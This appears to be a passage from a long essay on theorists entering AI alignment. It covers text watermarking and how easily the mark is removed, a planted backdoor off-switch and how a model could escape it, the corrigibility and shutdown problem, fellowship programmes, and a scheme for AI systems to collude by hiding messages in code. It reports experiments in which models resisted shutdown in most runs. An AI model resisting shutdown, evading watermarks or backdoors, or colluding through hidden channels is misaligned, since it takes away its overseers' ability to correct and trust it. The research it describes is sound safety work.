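Detection works because the chosen token tends to have a high r. In text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and ln(1/(1 − r)) averages 1. If the model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the server picks the one with the larger r, and the average rises to 1.5. With k equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If the model gives one token all the probability, the server must pick it whatever its r, and the average stays at 1.

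Suppose every token is a choice between two equally likely ones. Over 100 tokens, a human text totals about 100, give or take 10, and a marked text about 150, give or take 11. With a cut-off of 125, the key holder would wrongly flag about one human text in a hundred. Over 400 tokens, the totals are about 400 and 600, and with a cut-off of 500 the key holder would wrongly flag fewer than two human texts in a million.

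Aaronson proved that, in general, the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows in proportion to log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable probability of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If the entropy halves, detection takes four times as much text. Text with almost no entropy, such as a list of the first 200 prime numbers, can hardly be watermarked. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice.

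### Removing the mark

The watermark survives light editing because changing a word affects only five scores. In the 400-token example, 20 scattered changes would spoil at most 100 scores and leave a total of about 550, still above the cut-off.

A student can defeat the watermark by asking for the essay in French and putting it through a translation program, or by having another model paraphrase it. Aaronson's 2023 slides describe an even simpler trick, asking for an essay with "pineapple" between every two words and then deleting the pineapples. He suggested that a filter could refuse such requests, or that the watermarking function could work on single words instead of runs of five. But the second change would make the key favour the same words everywhere, and users might notice.

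The key has to stay secret, because anyone who had it could edit a text until the mark disappeared, or put OpenAI's mark on something vile. But then the public has to take OpenAI's word on whether a text carries the mark. Filan imagined the police asking whether a model had written a letter that helped a terrorist, and OpenAI saying no. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which anyone could check for the mark but only OpenAI could insert it, but he did not know how to build one.

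### OpenAI's decision

In November 2022 Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future versions of GPT. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool had been ready for about a year and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI then confirmed the tool existed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company said the tool handled light paraphrasing well but was "trivial" to bypass by translating the text, rewriting it with another model, or inserting a character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried that the tool would be unfair to some groups, such as non-native speakers.

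The surveys described by The Decoder (2024) suggest a commercial reason as well. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported a detection tool by four to one, but nearly a third of ChatGPT's users said it would put them off. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reported that the company had abandoned the idea, but OpenAI said in a statement that it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives.

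OpenAI had still not deployed Aaronson's watermarking method by late 2025, when his *Theory and AI Alignment* gave the company's fear of losing customers to a rival as one reason. Google DeepMind has put a very similar method into its Gemini models as part of its SynthID system. However, people must apply to use the detector, and Aaronson says Google has been stingy with access, so most of the professors who have begged him for such a tool still lack one.

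Other theorists, including Miranda Christ, Or Zamir, Boaz Barak and his former student Sam Gunn, have extended the mathematics. It is still an open question whether a watermark could be embedded in a text's ideas instead of its words, so that it survives translation, and nobody has yet settled precisely what that would mean.

### What the mark cannot show

The watermark passes the first three tests for an entry problem. A cryptographer can state it in her own terms, a referee can check the proofs, and neither needs a view on what makes alignment hard. It would have been an unlikely first step for an ordinary newcomer, though, because Aaronson had to find the problem before he could solve it. He got a prototype through his access to OpenAI, but the idea didn't depend on that access, and other people soon rediscovered parts of the scheme.

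The case that the watermark matters for alignment is weaker. A watermark shows where a text came from, and a model deceiving its overseers would leave the same mark as an honest one. Colleagues in alignment have told Aaronson that they care about stopping a superintelligence, not about term papers. He replies that the watermark raises the general question of whether anyone can stamp an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable. Such a stamp would help people notice an AI posing as a human. But a capable system could remove the current watermark to avoid detection as easily as a student can.

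A second idea of Aaronson's comes closer to controlling the system itself. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in certain simple networks. Even someone who can read all the weights cannot find it without solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. ARC's work on backdoors studies how to defend against them, whereas Aaronson proposed planting one on purpose as a hidden off-switch. The developers would train the model to shut down when it received a secret phrase, and even a model that could rewrite its own weights would be unable to identify what to delete.

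By 2025 other theorists had pointed out technical problems in the Goldwasser paper, and Aaronson saw a deeper one, which is that a model could escape a backdoor without finding it. It could run inside a program that blocks any shutdown command, or train a successor without the backdoor. He now asks how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up useful abilities. This question is more relevant to alignment than the watermark, but it is not yet well-posed.

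### Still looking for problems

Aaronson stayed at OpenAI for two years instead of the planned one, and a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving now supports a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In October 2025 he told a UK AISI workshop that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical, and that the fear was that these methods would fail against a superintelligence. He still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could do about this, only a collection of examples.

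One example continues ARC's work. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out which random neural networks the no-coincidence question makes sense for. If the networks are much wider than they are deep, their outputs for different inputs become unrelated only if the function each neuron computes averages zero over a bell curve. The common neuron that turns negative inputs into 0 fails this test because its average is above zero, but it passes once that average is subtracted. Aaronson likes the question because it has an answer, but he doubts the conjecture itself. He suspects that most networks with the surprising property have it for no reason anyone could read.

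Aaronson's group is looking for problems as well as people, and he has offered it to alignment researchers as a kind of theory consultancy. One problem came from Eric Neyman at ARC. Having all of a model's training data may make it possible to calculate facts about the model that are hard to calculate from the model alone. The problem is whether there is always a short, easily computed summary of the training data that works just as well.

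Aaronson found a possible counterexample in the mathematics of RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes, let the training data be a very long number x, and let the model be b^x mod N for a fixed b. Anyone who has x can easily compute c^x mod N for any other number c. A short digest of x would also be enough to do this, but nobody knows how to compute the digest without factoring N. A quantum computer could factor N, so Aaronson still needed an example that would be secure against one. Geoffroy Couteau proposed one based on encrypted computation. Aaronson liked it, but pointed out that somebody would have to create a secret key and withhold it from the training process.

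## The shutdown problem as a puzzle for decision theorists

Aaronson's hidden off-switch was meant for a model that might try to remove it. At MIRI, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had looked for a way to build an AI system with no reason to try. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers attempt to correct it. Almost any goal gives a system a reason not to cooperate, because it will achieve more if it keeps running with its goal unchanged. (Here "reason" and "prefer" describe how a system acts, whether or not it has a mind.)

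### A failed attempt that left a specification

Soares and colleagues reduced correction to its crudest form, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted a way of scoring outcomes such that an agent maximising its expected score would meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
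4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The simplest scoring rule gives the agent its normal score if the programmers don't press the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if they do.

Suppose an agent expects 10 points from normal work and a 50 per cent chance that someone will press its shutdown button. For 1 point of effort, it can cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

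| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent the press | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Cause the press | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If the reward c for a button press is below 7.75, the agent does best by preventing the press, and if c is above 10.25, by causing it. Between the two values the agent leaves the button alone, but if tampering loses the agent only 0.1 points, this safe range shrinks to about 9.78 to 10.03. A high reward is dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to make people press it. The value of normal work also changes as the agent has good or bad luck, so a fixed reward soon becomes too high or too low.

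Soares and colleagues then tried a variation on an idea by co-author Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford. They added a correction to the shutdown reward so that, whatever the agent does first, it expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. They proved that such an agent shuts down on command and will not give up any expected score to change the chance of a press.

This agent failed in two other ways. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses when they disobey. It also "manages the news". Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction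 raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open", but they gave readers a list of requirements, a model that fits on a page, and a proof of which requirement each proposal broke. Anyone with a new idea could test it against that list without caring about the rest of MIRI's programme. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, written for people who found the paper dry, stresses that the original paper's results follow from maximising expected utility and need no unusual theory of agents.

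The specification still leaves open what "shut down" means and how much effort the agent should spend on keeping its successors obedient. The meaning of "shut down" matters because an agent that has begun to put up a building, for example, might endanger people if it stopped its machines at once. Soares and colleagues raised both questions but did not answer them. They suspected that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether.

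### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, presented the puzzle to philosophers. Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued that decision theory, which describes how agents choose and how rational agents should choose, needs a third branch on how people want artificial agents to choose. He expected a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that an agent meeting them can be shut down, and a training method that produces such an agent. Philosophers have practice with conditions and proofs, and he hoped machine learning engineers would help with the training.

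Thornley kept the requirements that the agent obey the button, not interfere with it and otherwise be competent, but dropped the separate one about successors. His agents have preferences between "lotteries", which are sets of possible futures with the probabilities the agent assigns to them, and he did not assume that they maximise a score.

In his basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. He proved a theorem about agents that satisfy six conditions.

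| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about everything else that happens |
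| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If two prospects are equally good to it, moving probability from one to the other changes nothing |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one |

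The theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what would follow without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what would follow with one.

1. Let U be the agent's prospects if the button stays unpressed and P its prospects after a press. The agent doesn't care about tampering as such, so U is equally good to it whichever action it took, and so is P.
2. Looking one step ahead, the agent sees each action as a mixture of U and P. Preventing gives the most U, and causing gives the most P.
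3. If the agent prefers U to P, then by Better Chances it prefers the mixture with the most U. So it tries to prevent the press.

An agent could still have no preference between U and P. Thornley's next theorem shows why this is hard to arrange. It assumes Completeness, the condition that an agent faced with any two lotteries either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent that satisfies Completeness discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. So it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. With zero to five facts in each kind of run, there are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, and the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of them.

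So far the agent has given up nothing by tampering, but Thornley also proved that a patient agent will make sacrifices to do it. Suppose the fact-finder can discover 50 facts in its first hour, after which someone will shut it down. It could instead spend that hour blocking the button, discover nothing, and then discover 101 facts in the second hour before shutting down. A useful agent should prefer 101 facts in an hour's time to 50 now. If it also doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after an idle hour, it will give up all 50 facts to stop the button being pressed. An agent that is more patient, and so probably more useful, would give up more.

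Thornley meant the theorems as a guide to solutions, because anyone who wants to be sure that an agent won't tamper has to be sure that it breaks at least one of the conditions. Few of the conditions are attractive to break. An agent that broke Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead. Armstrong's method breaks Option Set Independence and has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. In 2024 Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly break while keeping the agent both useful and safe to shut down, but he was already working on Completeness.

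### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A POST agent may prefer one trajectory (the whole course of a run) to another only if both are the same length. It prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four, but has no preference between any long run and any short one.

Such an agent is not indifferent between long and short runs. If a person is exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra pound a year for one of them should settle the choice. But many people who cannot choose between two very different careers still could not choose if one paid slightly more. Decision theorists call a lack of preference that survives such a small improvement a preferential gap. It violates Completeness, so the argument about the 36 pairs no longer applies.

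The fact-finder shows how this could remove the incentive to give something up. Suppose there is still some chance that nobody will press the button until the end of the second hour if the fact-finder leaves it alone.

| Length of run | Facts if it leaves the button alone | Facts if it blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 50 | 0 |
| Two hours | 151 | 101 |

Blocking the button makes the longer run more likely, but leaves the agent with 50 fewer facts whether the run is short or long. An agent that compares its options one run length at a time will therefore not block the button. POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent compares uncertain prospects this way, so the proposal also needs an assumption about how the agent chooses under uncertainty.

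Other theorists have arrived at incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. One requirement is that blocking a shutdown the human wants should always be worse than some alternative.

The training method is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". As the name suggests, an agent earns less if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it does best by varying them. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and four colleagues published a test of it in 2026, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes. The agents move around a small grid of squares, collecting coins, and can step on a button that makes the game longer. Cullen and colleagues scored them on two measures:

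- Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split about 0.47, and always choosing the same length 0.
- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game. An agent that gets every coin in the short games and 90 per cent of them in the long ones, and plays each half the time, scores 0.95.

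According to Thorstad, who gives no exact scores, agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both. The title of Cullen and colleagues' paper also mentions language models, but Thorstad discusses only the grids. The result shows that the reward can produce the intended pattern of choices. It is weak evidence about an agent that knows what a shutdown is and can think of ways to avoid one, since the agents in the grid had only a square to step on or avoid.

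### A contest and a fellowship

Thornley's paper began as part of an entry to the AI Alignment Awards, which ran one contest on the shutdown problem and another on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $75,000 for the shutdown contest. The organisers told entrants they needed no experience in AI safety and advertised prizes of up to $100,000, though they expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

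According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, which Akash posted for the organisers in July 2023, the contests drew 118 submissions. Seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and five received honourable mentions of $1,000. As in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge, nobody won close to the largest prize on offer.

One critic found the plan to have students judge 500-word essays in the first round an odd way to find research progress. The critic also associated two of the expert judges, Soares and John Wentworth, with the minority view that alignment requires a scientific revolution. The organisers replied that their judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these problems. Both points have some merit. Anyone can use a published list of requirements to check which ones a proposal fails, but no entry was likely to meet them all, and choosing the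 most promising partial answer depends on a judge's view of alignment.

In a comment on Akash's post, the researcher Ryan Carey argued that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee requires, and recommended his own paper, *Human Control* (2023). The paper separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and all its subagents have shut down. It counts the problem as solved only if the people involved can expect to end up no worse off. Its attention to subagents restores the concern with successors that Thornley's three requirements leave in the background.

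In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, paid about a dozen academic philosophers to spend seven months as fellows. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and prizes at a machine learning conference. The organisers did not set the fellows one well-posed problem. They reasoned, in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, that the field is full of hard-to-define problems and that philosophers specialise in those.

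The fellows wrote eighteen papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. D'Alessandro's *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (2023) examined AI systems that follow moral rules. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI & Society* that agents built on language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini's profile page at the Center for AI Safety also lists a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. At least nine papers on AI risk, including Thornley's, appeared in one volume of that journal, so philosophers did take up the subject in their own profession's journals.

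One of the nine offers a rival answer to the shutdown problem. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), by Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes giving an AI system the goal of shutting down. If the system escaped human control and reached its own off-switch, it would press the switch and do no further harm. The proposal deliberately drops the requirement that an agent should not want to cause its off-switch to be pressed. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think the danger is not so serious.

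### Whether the formal agent resembles a trained model

Thorstad, also a philosopher, doubts that Thornley's theorems show much about catastrophic risk. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The agent in the theorem is like the dog before the command, since nobody has asked it to shut down. A request would change its situation, because the agent might take it as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. If the agent cares about what people want, it would also care whether it had defied them, and would then break the condition that it is indifferent to tampering.

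The idea that a request is evidence comes from work on agents that are uncertain about what people want. Soares and colleagues had argued in 2015 that uncertainty alone does not stop an agent from resisting people. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would study which drugs satisfy people most and would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them, because what it learns from a protest depends on how its makers designed it to learn.

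Thornley had also considered training agents to dislike tampering. One of his worries was that the aversion would be too narrow, so that an agent punished for blocking the button might still make threats, build a decoy button or copy itself. Another was that it would be too weak, so that an agent that behaved well in training might tamper when a much larger opportunity came up. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, which Thornley has not shown. An agent that doesn't always do what people want need not be that indifferent to them. They disagree mainly about how much concern for people ordinary training instils, which a theorem about preferences cannot settle.

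Experiments offer some evidence on whether language models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

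Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, since the task was harmless and the first instructions were unclear. The results also suggest that these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, lacked the stable preferences about shutdown that Thornley's agents have. This is not very reassuring, because the theorems describe one route to tampering, and a model that doesn't meet their conditions may tamper for some other reason.

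Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their work. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. Just as this person ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail, the agent ignores how its choices affect how long it runs. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 10. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 10. A neutral agent averages 5.5, yet gets the maximum Usefulness score because it collects every coin available at each length.

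Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The agent stays away from the button because it ignores its influence on the length of a run, but this also makes it collect less, so some loss is part of the design. With two equally likely lengths, an otherwise perfect agent collects at least half of what the best one could, but with ten such lengths it might collect little more than a tenth.

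Such a loss would make the property harder to maintain. Companies want agents that finish long tasks, and training for this rewards agents for continuing to run. Thornley noted in 2024 that if safe agents are not also useful, developers may build useful but unsafe ones instead. His doubts about trained aversions also apply to POST, since an agent could learn to vary the length of its runs in a gridworld and still care about shutdown in other settings.

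POST has two advantages over an aversion to tampering. The length of a run is much simpler to define than "button manipulation", so POST may be easier to train for consistently. An aversion also has to outweigh the agent's reasons for tampering every time, while a POST agent would have no such reasons. Soares and colleagues preferred designs that remove these reasons, and compared the alternative to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. But this second advantage lasts only if later training doesn't bring back the preference for longer runs, and experiments in a grid with coins cannot test that. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites Thornley's work on POST, aims to turn any trajectory into a test of shutdown behaviour. It would be more informative to run tests of that kind on models that have had further training.

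## Fellowships that match outside experts with alignment mentors

Thornley could start from a list of requirements that MIRI had published years before. An evolutionary biologist or a law professor who turns to alignment will rarely find such a list in her own field. A fellowship instead gives her a mentor, and they work out the problem together.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run a fellowship matching outside experts with alignment mentors since 2022. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name. Its founders expected that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, animal groups or economies would have knowledge that could help make AI safe. In 2023 the organisers knew of no other programme that gave people from such fields a way into technical safety research.

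### Choosing a fellow, a mentor and a question

The fellowship lasts about three months. The first one, in 2022, had 121 applicants. The organisers set a work task for about 60 of them, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20, who worked with 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and four from physics and the study of complex systems. The rest were biologists, economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. In their review, the organisers regretted attracting so few legal and political theorists. They also reported that six of the 20 had known almost nothing about AI risk, and ten had heard of it but knew none of the technical discussion. All the fellows joined a six-week reading group before they started.

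Applicants to PIBBSS don't need a project when they apply. For the cohort that starts in Cape Town in November 2026, the programme asks for a CV and a personal statement, then uses several rounds of interviews to draft a proposal and find a mentor (PIBBSS, 2026). Mentors make the final choice of fellows, as one of the programme's leaders explained in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's post.

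Since 2023 each fellow has also written three reports, at the start, middle and end of the project. They cover the goal, the plan, the "theory of change" (how the result would reduce risk) and a "pre-mortem", in which the fellow imagines the project has failed and explains why. Fellows must therefore argue for the project's relevance at the outset, which Critch had mostly put off doing in his problems for mathematicians. None of the headings covers how a third party would recognise success.

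| Cohort | Place | Fellows | Mentors | What the organisers reported about later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mostly remote | 20 | 14 | A significant effect on 12 fellows, and 3 to 5 lasting collaborations |
| 2023 | Remote, then Prague | 18 | 11 | Some fellows joined safety organisations or taught courses on AI safety (no totals) |
| 2024 | London | 12 | At least 9 | Several moves into AI safety, and one postdoctoral offer (no totals) |
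| Winter 2026–27 | Cape Town | About 20 planned | Not announced | |

The programme ran further cohorts in 2025 and summer 2026, and had more than 73 alumni by July 2026. The organisers seem to have published applicant numbers only for 2022.

### Three fellows and their questions

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, joined in 2023. Tort law makes people who cause harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to take care. That reason weakens when the harm is so large that no company could pay for it and no insurer would cover it. Weil asked how liability could still make an AI developer bear such a risk. He proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was not careless.

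Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. It also carries a one in a hundred chance of a smaller accident that the company can afford. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the company expects to pay an extra $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the larger risk.

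A tort lawyer can argue about this proposal without knowing how a language model works. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million probability, and nobody can do that with much confidence. Other lawyers could accept Weil's reasoning and still disagree about whether the proposal would work. He published the paper, and the organisers' review of the 2023 fellowship listed his move into alignment as a highlight.

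Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, came a year later and took up a problem in singular learning theory. In Bayesian statistics, a quantity called the free energy measures how poorly a model accounts for the data, and it includes a penalty for complexity. For an ordinary model with d parameters and n data points, the penalty is about (d/2) log n. This formula fails for neural networks, because many different settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour. The statistician Sumio Watanabe showed that the penalty then has the form

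λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where λ and m depend on the shape of the set of best settings.

For example, suppose a model predicts y = a·b·x, and the true value of y is always 0 apart from noise. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2. With 10,000 data points, the ordinary formula gives a penalty of 9.2, while Watanabe's first two terms give 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. When the total is that small, the remainder can matter as much as those two terms. Liokumovich derived terms in the remainder and also extended a standard method for choosing a Bayesian's starting beliefs so that it covers singular models.

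Another mathematician can check his result, so it easily passes the second test. Its relevance is less certain, because the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by adjusting the parameters in small steps. Guillaume Corlouer, a fellow in 2023, had simulated this kind of training on models with one or two dimensions. The theory's predictions held when training moved from an ordinary region into a singular one, but seemed to conflict with the results when training got stuck. A correct theorem about the free energy might therefore not explain much about how a real network learns.

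Matthew Clarke, who had worked in biomedical research, used his 2024 fellowship to study sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many separate "features". Researchers often treat features as independent. If two independent features each appear on one word in a hundred, they should appear together on about one word in ten thousand. Clarke measured how often features occur together, a count anyone with the same model can repeat, and found a heavy-tailed pattern, in which some combinations are far more common than independence would predict.

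Some questions stayed vague. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, asked which "fundamentally different or unexpected capabilities" might appear in groups of language models but not in a single stronger model. He ran several experiments on this question, but two referees could easily disagree about whether a capability was fundamentally different.

### When a field's knowledge doesn't carry over

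About half of the 2022 projects concerned the general nature of agents, minds and complex systems. The organisers judged that roughly half of these went well. A philosopher of mind or a physicist could discuss such questions with an alignment researcher in terms they already shared.

Projects about current machine learning methods had more uneven results, and their mentors were less enthusiastic afterwards. To explain something about deep learning, an evolutionary biologist first has to establish what in a network corresponds to a gene or to selection, and nobody has worked this out in enough detail. Most of the successful projects came from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

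The organisers acknowledged that the easier projects would affect safety only indirectly, by improving foresight about AI behaviour or informing later work. So a mentor doesn't remove the tension between fitting a problem to the expert's skills and making it relevant to safety, though a mentor can help a fellow see where the two conflict.

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, wrote in the discussion of the donor's post that she had not been entirely happy with the research of the first two years. She said many theoretical ideas had seemed compelling but led nowhere, because nothing forced the researchers to make them testable. Aaronson had made a similar complaint about alignment in general. PIBBSS responded by looking for theories that could yield predictions about real systems, and Ammann favoured giving 10 to 15 per cent of places to experimental machine learning.

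The donor worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability and would stop taking in strange ideas. Adam Scholl doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. One of Ammann's successors said it would, and that he expected Carnot and Shannon had learned a good deal from the industry around them. In their review of the 2024 fellowship, the organisers reported more work on present-day systems and planned a better balance between technical and theoretical projects in later cohorts.

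### Programmes where the mentor brings the question

Fellows in MATS, the programme for which Hebbar wrote his exercises, usually start from a mentor's question. MATS runs for 12 weeks and describes its fellows as "emerging researchers". Applicants choose among tracks, one of which covers theory, and then among streams within a track. After a central review, each stream can set its own tests before interviews. Each stream has its own agenda and methods, and some mentors list projects in advance. In a governance stream, for instance, MATS's *AI Futures Project* suggests writing a menu of policies for the period just after AI with general human-level abilities arrives.

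This saves the newcomer from looking for a problem, and the mentor has already decided that the problem matters. But the newcomer has to find a stream that fits her. A complexity theorist would do well with a mentor who works on complexity theory, while a specialist in army ants might not find a suitable stream. MATS does not appear to publish separate figures for its theory track, so it is hard to say how many established theorists it has attracted.

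PIBBSS mentors also have agendas, and they choose their fellows. When a reader asked why the 2022 review had no links to the research, an organiser replied that some projects served mainly to inform the mentor's own work and might never lead to a publication. Other mentors left the fellow in charge. One mentor in 2023 said he had mostly listened to his fellow's weekly findings and encouraged him to continue. How far a mentor steers a fellow seems to depend more on the pair than on the programme's rules.

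Funders sometimes do part of a mentor's job, as when staff at UK AISI's Alignment Project help applicants sharpen their proposals.

### Asking the agendas for open problems

The organisation Iliad runs ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment where participants propose and lead the sessions. The first took place in 2024. The second, ODYSSEY, ran for five days in Berkeley in August 2025, and Iliad expected more than 100 people. Beforehand, some of those involved tried to collect open problems from different research agendas to present there.

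In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked a mailing list on "guaranteed safe AI" for contributions in July 2025. Researchers in that field want AI systems to come with proofs that they meet a specification. ARC had already sent questions about heuristic arguments, and a group working on causality had sent research directions. Kumar kept the bar low, calling "submission" a strong word and welcoming both broad and specific ideas.

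Quinn Dougherty, who gave the only reply on the list, said he often struggled to write down open problems for this agenda. Much of his thinking was about basic engineering to get better performance out of existing models. He could list approaches he hadn't had time to try, but he saw those as free ideas and thought people solving an open problem should find their own approach. The agenda also contained plenty of unsolved modelling problems, but he didn't know which ones researchers funded by ARIA, the British agency, were already working on.

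He then sent a problem for programming language theorists, about how two AI systems might collude by hiding messages in the code they write. The programs "x" and "x + 0" always give the same result, but the second takes an extra step, so the systems could use one to mean "yes" and the other to mean "no". Dougherty defined a hidden meaning as a case where two programs give the same results but run differently. He also sketched a certificate showing that two programs match in their results, length, number of steps and use of inputs.

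The certificate is precise enough for a theorist to start proving things about it at once, but, as Dougherty pointed out, it doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden messages. It treats "x + y" and "y + x" as matching, so colluders could still use the order as a code. It would also miss a bribe written into a variable name. Dougherty called his notes unsatisfying because he had no example of a meaningful message that could get through the kind of channel he had defined. He didn't know whether the problem was tractable.

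Dougherty knew his field well and wanted to help, but he could not quickly produce a problem that was both exact and clearly about collusion. This may have been easier for other agendas, judging by ARC's contribution. The finished list does not seem to be public.

Iliad has had more visible success in teaching. It now runs the Iliad Intensive, a full-time course of about a month for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The course materials that Udell announced in 2026 include exercises with solutions, much like the end-of-chapter problems in textbooks for a settled science. They can teach a mathematician the methods of several research agendas, but the answers are already known, so she still needs someone to help her find an open question.

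Iliad also publishes a journal meant to connect academics with the Alignment Forum, where much alignment research first appears. Its first issue had nine papers (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025, *Proceedings of ILIAD*).

### Few mentors and few professors

The PIBBSS organisers wrote in 2022 that "mentorship is scarce in the field". They considered relying more on other fellows, research facilitators and junior AI researchers. In 2023 a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers thought this went well, but they allowed it only when a proposal excited them and the fellow had already shown an ability to work alone. Few newcomers to alignment could meet that standard.

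Demand for mentors is growing. PIBBSS is running two cohorts in 2026 instead of one. Iliad planned a fellowship for September, then added three more, starting in October, November and December, because "Timelines are short" (Iliad, 2026). Past mentors seem willing to continue. Eight of the nine who answered the question in 2024 said they were likely to mentor again, though people who enjoyed mentoring may have been more likely to answer.

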